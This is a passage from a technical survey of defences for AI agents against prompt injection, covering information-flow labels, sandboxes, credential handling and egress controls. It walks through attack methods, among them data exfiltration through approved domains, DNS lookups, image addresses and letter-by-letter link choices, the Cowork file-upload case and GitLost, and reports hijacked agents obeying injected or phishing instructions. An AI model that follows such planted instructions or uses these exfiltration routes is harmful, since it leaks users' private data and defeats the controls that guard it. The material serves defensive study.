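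The labels also had an advantage they wouldn't have in real use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in data wrongly marked as trusted. A company labeling its own mail and files has no list of the fields attackers will use.

In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES, which began as research, was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Another Microsoft post describes prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding agent and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. In one scenario, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository asking for information from a private one. An agent that obeyed would post the private information as a public comment. The permitted-flow policy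 blocks this because not everyone who can read the comment is allowed to read the private repository.

### Measuring how often the agent needs a person

The completion rates above count a blocked call as final, but in practice an agent can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the earlier comparisons were unfair because many unprotected agents already ask before every consequential action. Those studies compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected one that would need a person to watch it.

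They propose two measures. Let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of calls in run τᵢ that violate the policy and so need approval. The human-approval load is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks

The task completion rate at *k*, or TCR@*k*, is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (1/*n*) × |{*i* : τᵢ completes task *i* and *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*}|

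Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them, with zero, one and two approvals, and fails the fourth after five requests. Its load is 3. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@2 is 75%.

Kolluri and colleagues then modified FIDES to do better on these measures and called the new version PRUDENTIA. It gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid calls that would need approval. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to. The planner can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

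With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed far fewer approvals on AgentDojo than the alternatives did.

| Agent with GPT-5 | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

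The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES, with a TCR@0 of 42.5% against 50.3% and a load of 23.8 against 7.8. Part of the difference in load arises because the measure ignores failed tasks, and FIDES completed fewer tasks than PRUDENTIA, so it had fewer approvals to count. PRUDENTIA also cost roughly twice as much as FIDES to run with that model, and four to ten times as much as the ordinary agent with the same checks.

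Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain injections. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues report similar results for FIDES on WASP, so the benchmark provides stronger evidence for hiding untrusted data than for PRUDENTIA's additions.

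Both measures come from runs without an attack and assume that the user approves every legitimate request. The claim that no attack succeeds also assumes that the user rejects every malicious request.

### When everything becomes restricted

Labels only get stricter as an agent combines data, so after enough steps almost everything may be labelled untrusted and readable by almost nobody. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep and measures it in simulated teams of agents, without language models. Each agent kept the strictest label it had met, and the measure was the share of tool calls that ran under, or introduced, a sensitive label.

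In five-agent teams running tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, labels affected about 5 percentage points more of the calls when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents were connected directly. Labels spread less in larger teams and when only a few specific agents had the sensitive tools. But if every agent can message every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Even with an ideal layout, labels kept spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a way to relax labels.

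One way to slow the spread of labels is to work out which inputs affected an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing an input and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. None of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a FIDES-style policy, though up to about 8% of such calls could still get through if those 34 were a random sample. These results are promising, but estimating the flows gives up the certainty that was the main reason for using labels.

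*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict join rule and gives the agent ways to recover. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once the labels block an agent from sending something, further reading cannot unblock it, because reading can only tighten the labels. APPA therefore lets the agent create a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted data. The copy returns an answer from a fixed set, and the original agent's labels do not change. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, in which APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. An injection can still make the copy choose a false answer from the set.

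### Wrong and missing policies

Costa and colleagues wrote policies for 27 AgentDojo tools by hand. For 21 of them, including the tool that sends money, the policy checked whether the decision to make the call was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. FIDES would correctly label the false account number in the caterer's invoice as untrusted, but the policy would still allow the payment if the planner decided to pay before reading the invoice. A stricter policy that checked the label would block this payment, but it would also block payment of a legitimate bill.

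*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks in which the injected text contains false data instead of instructions. For example, the text may imitate the marks that separate fields, so that a quarantined model extracts the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL with its policies off and 23.1% with its normal policies on. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks the influence of branches, stopped all of them. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

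Policies also catch mistakes in the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so the injected text could determine which tool was called. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Labels alone also can't resolve some attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares the few attacks left over from tests of four systems and finds that the same cases recur. In one, the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker has altered. The labels correctly show that the payment details are untrusted, but not whether the user meant to pay that account.

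Somebody also has to turn an organisation's rules into a form that software can check. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which may vary between tasks. Developers can ask a language model to translate the rule into a formal policy, but to prove the translation correct, they would have to show that both versions lead to the same decision in every situation the agent could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can check this directly, because the original rule is ambiguous.

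Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checks only the data the agent already holds would allow the call, because it would not receive the ledger's label until after the email was sent. Before checking the call, APPA adds the label that the tool is expected to produce. Somebody must already have declared that label. If nobody has, APPA marks the result as unknown and blocks any call whose policy depends on it until an approved process assigns a label.

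FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantees don't cover an attacker who writes one.

### Approving exceptions

Any system that people want to use will need exceptions to its rules. Endorsement lets the agent treat untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets it release private data to a new reader. Both kinds of exception are old in computer security and hard to authorise safely.

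The damage from a mistaken approval depends on how much the approval covers. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the agent can't reuse it to send the same data elsewhere. In PRUDENTIA, an endorsement covers everything in the data. If an attacker slips an eleventh job into an email that lists ten, a user who endorses the email without noticing approves that job too. Broader approvals mean fewer requests, which users might read more carefully, but each mistake would do more damage. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because the decision to release private data depends too much on the situation for a blanket approval.

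An attacker can't skip the approval step, because ordinary software decides when it appears, but may control some of the text that the user sees there. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user the labels and the source of the data, which the attacker can't change, but they leave the design of such an interface to future work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that digital signatures could also inform the decision, for instance by confirming that a project's maintainer wrote a set of instructions, though those instructions may still be harmful.

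### State kept between tasks

An attack can also take effect some time after the agent reads the malicious data. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the software discarded the labels on Monday night, the account number now looks like part of the agent's own memory.

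*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the planner receives only a description of what is in storage, such as "payment details from the invoice", not the stored text. It writes a complete plan, and software checks the labels through every step before any tool runs. Anything inside a branch also takes on the label of the branch's condition, which guards against a kind of leak that FIDES allows. If the plan fails the check, SPA rejects it and doesn't allow another attempt, because repeated attempts could let an unsafe plan pass.

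To test this, Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests and called the resulting benchmark AgentDojo-MQ. They ran a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on both AgentDojo-MQ and the original.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
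| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

SPA's memory worked fairly well. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where the earlier request had saved one. But the checks rejected about 53% of runs on AgentDojo, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

In these tests, the label checks added little security in return. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so on AgentDojo the checks prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs. On AgentDojo-MQ, the 0.2% is two runs. SPA had rejected the plan in both, but the benchmark's checker still recorded a success.

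The attack was also a poor test of memory. When Girrens and Wang showed the stored text to the planner, which should have made delayed attacks much easier, the success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Most of the injected instructions were written to work immediately and never influenced a later plan. They say that future tests need attacks designed to take effect after being stored, including false values that become dangerous only when a later request uses them.

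## Limiting the files, credentials and write access an agent has

The monitors described so far check each tool call before it runs. But a coding agent's call is often a request to run a program, and the monitor can't check what the program does once it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. For example, if a rule blocks the command for deleting files, a hijacked agent can write a script that deletes them and ask to run it. A sandbox's limits still apply while the script runs, because the operating system enforces them on the program and on everything the program starts.

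### What a sandbox isolates

Programs open files and use the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's programs share a kernel with the rest of the computer.

Under process restrictions, the agent's programs run directly on the user's system, and the operating system refuses any request that breaks a policy, such as a write outside the project folder. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux apply restrictions of this kind.

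A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, so they see the host's files only if someone shares them. But an ordinary container still uses the host's kernel, so a hijacked coding agent, which can run arbitrary code, can try to exploit a kernel bug and take over the machine. gVisor reduces this risk by handling the container's requests in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

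A virtual machine has its own full kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. An attacker who controls everything inside the machine must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends this kind of isolation and argues that its overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls.

None of this protects anything that the agent reaches through an account. Even if the Project X agent ran in a virtual machine, the injected line could make it forward the correspondence, because the mail server is outside the machine.

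*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. The attacks arrived through messages or malicious add-ons, and each counted as successful if it worked once in three tries. Five tested sandboxing, for instance by trying to overwrite the agent's code or collect stored credentials. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none of the five. Nanobot blocked all five with its optional sandbox switched on. IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each, and small mistakes left IronClaw's configuration and NemoClaw's system prompt exposed.

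NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, but 11 of the 16 attacks worked against it. In one, a user extracted another user's data without needing to escape to the host, because NemoClaw did not isolate users from each other.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products. The choice depends partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

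| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach on the user's computer | What a hijacked agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | Files in the current session |
| Claude Code | Developer's machine, under Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Files it can read, and a workspace it can change | The project in the workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's desktop | Folders mounted in the machine | Files in those folders |

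In each case, a hijacked agent could also misuse any outside services that the user has connected.

The claude.ai container exposes the least because its files last only one session. Anthropic's main concern there is protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

Claude Code's sandbox allows reads, allows writes inside the workspace, and denies network access by default. A hijacked agent could therefore delete the project or hide a flaw in its code. In the phishing exercise described earlier, this sandbox alone might not have stopped the agent from reading the employee's cloud credentials, but the network block would have stopped it from sending them out. Anthropic recommends also blocking access to the credentials folder. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get that process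 to run a command without the sandbox.

Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands, so the virtual machine's boundary is always on. The user chooses a workspace folder, and the machine can access only that folder and Claude's settings folder. Anything an attacker plants in either folder survives the session, so the agent may read it again in the next session.

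### Permission prompts

Claude Code originally had no such sandbox. It could read freely but asked the user before every write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic saw approval fatigue within weeks. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

Neither the 93% approval rate nor the 84% reduction in permission prompts measures incidents. A 93% approval rate would be ideal if 93% of the requests were harmless and users refused the rest, but the rate doesn't show how many harmful requests users approved. Prompts can disappear because the sandbox has made an action safe, or because an action that is still harmful no longer needs approval. For example, a hijacked agent can now sabotage the workspace without triggering a prompt.

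Anthropic does not report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. It found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users and interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step, which becomes harder as the agent's commands grow more complex.

NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time an agent asks to reach outside its sandbox, because an attacker can reuse a stored one. If a user once lets the agent edit a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, a later prompt injection could make the agent add malicious code to that file without the user being asked again. Asking every time interrupts users more often, so NVIDIA combines approvals with fixed rules. The agent can work freely in most of its workspace, the organisation blocks access to the most sensitive files even if the user approves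 it, and the agent asks for approval for everything else.

### Credentials and read-only access

A hijacked agent can't steal a credential that never enters its sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with reduced permissions. Revoking this token doesn't cancel the user's own access. NVIDIA similarly recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker issue short-lived tokens for each task.

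Giving a token a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, but does little against an attack that uses it immediately, so the token's permissions matter more. In the Project X case, the agent could use a token that only allows reading mail, and a separate component could hold permission to send the summary to the manager. As with a fixed plan, the injected line could then change only the summary.

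A proxy outside the sandbox can hold a key and add it to the agent's requests. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse, since a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy. GitHub's *Security Architecture* similarly warns that its proxy can't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container.

Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging data, and Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more uses than one that can change it. For files, Cowork offers read-only access, read-write access, and read-write access without deletion. The no-delete mode keeps an agent from emptying a folder, though the agent could presumably still overwrite a document. In every mode, the software must follow any shortcut before it checks a file's location, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder could lead to a file outside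 it.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A sandbox can't help if an attacker's code runs before the sandbox or its rules apply. The three Claude Code vulnerabilities mentioned earlier were of this kind. In the simplest, a developer downloads a code repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could refuse, and the attacker didn't need to trick the model.

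Anthropic fixed these flaws by requiring the user's agreement before the agent reads or runs anything from the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Automated systems may have no user to ask. *GitInject* (2026) describes attacks on agents that run when someone proposes a change to a repository. A stranger can include a configuration file in the change, and the agent may load it as trusted guidance for the project. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code this way, though some may not be vulnerable.

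A hijacked agent could also write the malicious settings itself. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a hook the agent adds to the workspace could later run without the sandbox's restrictions. NVIDIA therefore says that an agent must never change its own configuration files, even inside the workspace or with the user's approval. Organisations may also want to stop employees from loosening the rules. In October, GitHub (2026) released a local sandbox for its Copilot coding assistant that lets companies set policies developers cannot weaken.

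### GitHub's full design

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which developers use to automate work such as sorting bug reports, combines most of these controls. Developers write instructions and settings in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into a job for GitHub Actions, which runs tasks in response to events in a repository. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub released the tool on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October.

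In an ordinary Actions job, every program can read the same stored keys. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March, describes a design that assumes the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. It splits the job into separate parts:

- The agent runs in its own container, with no permission to change anything on GitHub.
- An API proxy holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it.
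- A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact.
- A tool gateway starts each MCP server in a separate container and holds the credentials those servers need.
- A component called safe outputs records the changes the agent wants to make, and other jobs check and carry them out after it has stopped.

Suppose a project uses a workflow in which an AI agent reads bug reports and can open new issues, GitHub's term for reports and discussion threads. A stranger comments on one report, telling the agent to find the project's access token, send it to an outside server and open fifty issues advertising a fake download.

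1. Before the agent starts, software checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has the required role. If the stranger doesn't, nothing runs. Suppose a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, triggers it later.
2. Software cleans the text of the event that started the workflow. It disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into plain text and removes links to unapproved sites. An instruction in plain English would survive this.
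3. The agent asks for the rest of the discussion. The gateway removes anything whose author isn't trusted enough. By default, an agent on a public repository sees content only from owners, members and collaborators, so the attack ends here.
4. But suppose the maintainer has lowered the threshold so that the agent can read strangers' bug reports. The agent reads the comment and obeys it. It finds no access token in its container, and the firewall blocks its connection to the outside server. It asks for fifty new issues, but safe outputs only writes the requests to a file.
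5. After the agent stops, a second model examines the file for leaked secrets and malicious code. It can block every change, but it may also miss something.
6. Ordinary software checks the structure and number of the requests, cleans their text and links, and confirms the target repository. If the developer set a maximum of three issues, it rejects all fifty.
7. A job with only the permissions it needs makes any changes that pass.

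GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) acknowledges that an agent can still post plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The checks are much better at restricting the kind and number of changes than at detecting false text, so a careful attacker would ask the agent for one believable issue instead of fifty.

The specification also covers attacks that leave files or data for a more trusted process to use. The agent can write to the workspace, and a later process with permission to change the repository may use files from it. A hijacked agent could plant a folder disguised as a copy of another repository. GitHub therefore consults a list of repositories made before the agent ran, and checks the destination against any allowlist before sending changes. Cached data carries a similar risk, so GitHub keeps separate caches for different levels of trust and lets data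 pass only from more trusted runs to less trusted ones.

### Filtering what the agent reads

Step 3 uses integrity filtering, which GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains in detail. Like FIDES, integrity filtering labels data by source, but it removes untrusted text from the results instead of storing it in a variable.

The highest level covers code that has been merged into the project's main version. The lower levels cover, in descending order, content from owners, members and collaborators, content from other contributors, and content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history. The agent never sees content from blocked users. A developer sets the lowest level that a workflow may read. GitHub suggests allowing a code-review agent to read only merged code, while an agent that sorts bug reports needs to read contributions from the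 community.

The filter therefore gives the least protection to the agents that most need to read strangers' text. Maintainers can approve individual items by adding a label or, if the developer has enabled it, an emoji reaction. This approval works well if they notice any malicious instruction first. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that the filter treats as trusted.

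The filter also doesn't prevent an agent from disclosing private data that it is allowed to read. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack by researchers at the security firm Noma on a workflow that could read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments. The researchers posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. When an automated process assigned the issue, the workflow started, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. Adding the word "Additionally" to the request helped get past GitHub's safeguards. The attack needed no stolen credential because the workflow already had the read and write access that the agent used.

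The GitLost attack could work only if someone had given the workflow extra access. By default, the reading tools can access only the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. GitHub's October specification lists private-to-public leaks as a separate threat and describes a default block on them for private workflows. The GitLost workflow ran in a public repository, so it isn't clear whether that block would have stopped the attack.

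Developers can also bypass the staged writes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An organisation using the product may therefore have much weaker containment than the standard design provides.

### What isolation costs

Many coding agents are designed to have full access to the computer and break when run in a container. GitHub offers a mode that lets the agent use the host's programming tools without changing them, but this mode also gives the agent write access to the home and temporary folders. Staging has a drawback too, because the agent can't see the result of a change before the agent stops running. To open an issue and refer to it elsewhere, the agent has to use a temporary name until a later job creates the issue.

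Anthropic's Cowork at first ran its agent loop inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic had to move the loop to the host, where the agent can still respond and help the user fix the problem. The code that the agent writes still runs inside the machine, and Anthropic considers the effect of the move on security minimal. But in the original design, nothing outside the machine could grant the agent an exception, and the new design may lack that advantage.

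Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, because updates to the virtual machine could break them and some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. The virtual machine no longer confines these servers, so users and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security team. Many companies use software to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. GitHub's design recovers some visibility by logging activity that crosses a boundary. The firewall records the addresses the agent contacts, the API proxy records details of its requests to the model, and the gateway records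 its tool calls.

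## Controlling where an agent can send data

An agent with an internet connection can send out anything it can read, even from inside a sandbox. Few agents can do their jobs without some connection. A coding agent downloads software packages, a research agent opens web pages, and the Project X agent has to send mail. Egress controls limit where an agent can send data, in what form and with whose credentials. Typically, software blocks every destination except those on an approved list, called an allowlist. Willison argues that, of the three conditions for data theft, the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. But developers first have to find every way the agent can send data out.

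### The ways out

- The agent can make a direct request, for example by running a command that uploads a file.
- It can write an image or a link whose web address contains the stolen data. The user's browser loads the image automatically, which delivers the address to the attacker's server. Messaging apps that preview links do the same without a click, and the security firm PromptArmor found that OpenClaw is exposed to this by default when people use it through Telegram.
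- It can look up a domain name. Computers find a website by sending its name to the domain name system (DNS), and the query reaches a server run by the domain's owner. A hijacked agent can put a stolen key at the front of the name.
- It can write somewhere that outsiders can read, like the public comment in the GitLost attack.
- It can use an approved service that also accepts data from strangers, such as an online form or a file store.

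*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used DNS. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command for testing connections, on a domain name containing those keys. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but it mistakenly allowed `ping` without approval.

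Data leaks through images and link previews are easy to overlook because the agent's computer doesn't make the request. In SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory described earlier, the user's app loaded an invisible image whose address contained the user's data. A filter around the agent's sandbox can't block a request from the user's browser, so the software that displays the agent's replies needs its own control. One option is a content security policy, which limits the sites the browser may load images from. Microsoft used one to fix an image leak in Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

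### One request through a filtering proxy

Developers often enforce an allowlist with an egress proxy, a server that forwards the agent's traffic and can block it. The proxy is useful only if the agent has no other route out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy outside it. Docker similarly blocks connections that bypass the web proxy for its agent sandboxes.

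Suppose a hijacked coding agent runs a script that tries to upload a project's keys to an attacker's website. A thorough proxy handles the request in four steps.

1. Name resolution turns the website's name into a numerical address. If the sandbox can do this itself, the DNS query may carry data out before the proxy has checked anything. It is safer for the sandbox to pass the name to the proxy, which can check it before looking it up.
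2. The destination check compares the name with the allowlist. The attacker's site isn't on it, so the proxy refuses the request. If the site were on the list, this check would reveal nothing about what the site does with an upload.
3. The credential check confirms whose account the request uses. The proxy has to decrypt the request for this, because the key or token is inside the encrypted part.
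4. Logging records the destination, the time and the amount of data, much as GitHub's firewall does. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, the log can't show what the agent sent.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and it relies on the website name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this through domain fronting, in which it gives an approved name in the visible part of the connection and the name of a different site, hosted on the same network, in the encrypted part. Anthropic recommends that customers who need stronger guarantees use a proxy that decrypts traffic, which can compare the two names. Such a proxy can also read every password the agent sends, so it needs careful protection.

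Redirects cause a similar problem. An approved site may forward visitors to any address, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a check on the first address alone would miss this. The proxy can check the next address as a new request if the agent's computer follows the redirect, but not if the approved service fetches the next page on the agent's behalf, because that request never passes through the proxy.

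*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026) tested an allowlist on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A web page told the agent to send an API key to the attacker's server. The agent did so in all 30 runs without defences, and in 20 of 30 when its system prompt forbade it to follow instructions from web pages. With the allowlist on, the agent tried in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. This result was almost guaranteed, because the attacker used an unapproved domain, evil-collector.net, and didn't try to send the data through an approved site. The test confirms that the filter works when the model has been hijacked, but not that it would stop an attacker who knows which sites are approved.

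NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict egress controls forced the company's own team of professional attackers to do everything through the agent. This was slower and less reliable than working over a direct connection to the agent's computer, which the team could often open without the controls. The attackers could still persuade agents to reveal credentials in the chat. An egress proxy can't prevent this, because the attacker is a user and the reply is the agent's normal output. NVIDIA gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

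### The phished employee

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, an employee ran a prompt from an email that looked like a colleague asking for help. The prompt was a direct request to send off cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

The model's own defences had nothing to detect because the instructions came from the user, and Anthropic believes a human contractor would also have followed those instructions. The agent's environment was the only reliable defence, because file and network rules apply no matter who requests an action.

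Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with the file and network rules switched on, so the 24 thefts show only how reliably the attack worked without them. The claim that the rules would have stopped it is inferred from how they work. That inference is strong for a rule with no exceptions but weaker for one that the user can waive. By default, Claude Code's sandbox asks the user whether to allow a new domain, and an employee who has just agreed to run a colleague's prompt might well say yes. According to Anthropic, administrators can choose a setting that refuses unlisted domains without asking.

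The 25 runs also used a single prompt, so they provide little evidence about how other prompts would do, and none about how many employees would fall for the email.

The working attack prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Anthropic's staff shared it on the company's Slack, and someone then noticed that some internal agents read Slack. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

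### How files left through an approved domain

In the phishing exercise, an allowlist would have blocked the attacker's server. But in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to steal files through a domain that Cowork's allowlist had to include.

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file found online, which claims to contain instructions for analysing such documents. It also contains an injection in tiny white text on a white background.
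3. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude reads the injection. It tells Claude to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's own file service, using an API key that belongs to the attacker.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds api.anthropic.com on the allowlist, and forwards the upload.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

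Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

The allowlist correctly included the domain for Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work, but that domain also accepts uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that domain.

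Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that intercepts and decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. A hijacked agent can still upload files, but only under the user's own session.

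The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's. But an agent that gained full control of the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy more easily than if the proxy ran outside.

Willison has collected other cases in which data could leave through something the developers had allowed.

| Product | What the developers allowed | How data could leave |
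|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images from a domain that had since expired | Researchers registered the domain and received the data |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Browsing to webhook.site, on the default allowlist | Anyone can use the site to log incoming requests |
| Superhuman AI, January 2026 | Images from docs.google.com | Google Forms, on the same domain, saves data sent in a web address |
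| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox without approval | Opening the email loaded images from outside sites |

The Superhuman case also shows that an agent allowed only to download can still send data out. Loading an image is a download, but the image's address can carry data to a service that stores it.

Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing all of github.com may give a hijacked agent a way to send data out. A narrower rule might allow only one project's files on that domain. To apply this rule, a proxy has to read the full address, which usually means decrypting the traffic. Even then, the proxy may not have the information the permitted-flow policy requires about who will read an upload. No list of domains helps if the agent sends data to an approved tool that an attacker has poisoned.

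### Approving exact addresses

A research agent can't do much if it can only visit a few trusted domains, so OpenAI and Anthropic also limit which exact web addresses their agents can open. This blocks the usual attack, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent add private data to the end of an address. But an attacker can prepare many addresses in advance and have the agent reveal the data through which ones it opens.

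Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security firm extracted private data from ChatGPT, which by then refused to modify web addresses. The firm sent the user an email containing one address for each letter and digit. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with the inbox, it read the email, found the private data and opened the matching addresses one by one to spell it out. Because the requests could arrive out of order, the researchers also made a separate address for each character in each position. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December.

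In January, OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT can automatically open an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. Such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, because the crawler has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler hasn't found the address, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user.

The rule doesn't stop an attacker from assigning a public page to each letter and digit, then having the agent load those pages in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has the 36 indexed pages this requires. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper on the rule.

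Claude had a similar weakness until mid-2026. Its web tool could open addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and any link on a page it had already opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Each page had links for the next set of letters, and the site's log recorded which ones Claude chose. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

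### How much a choice of address can leak

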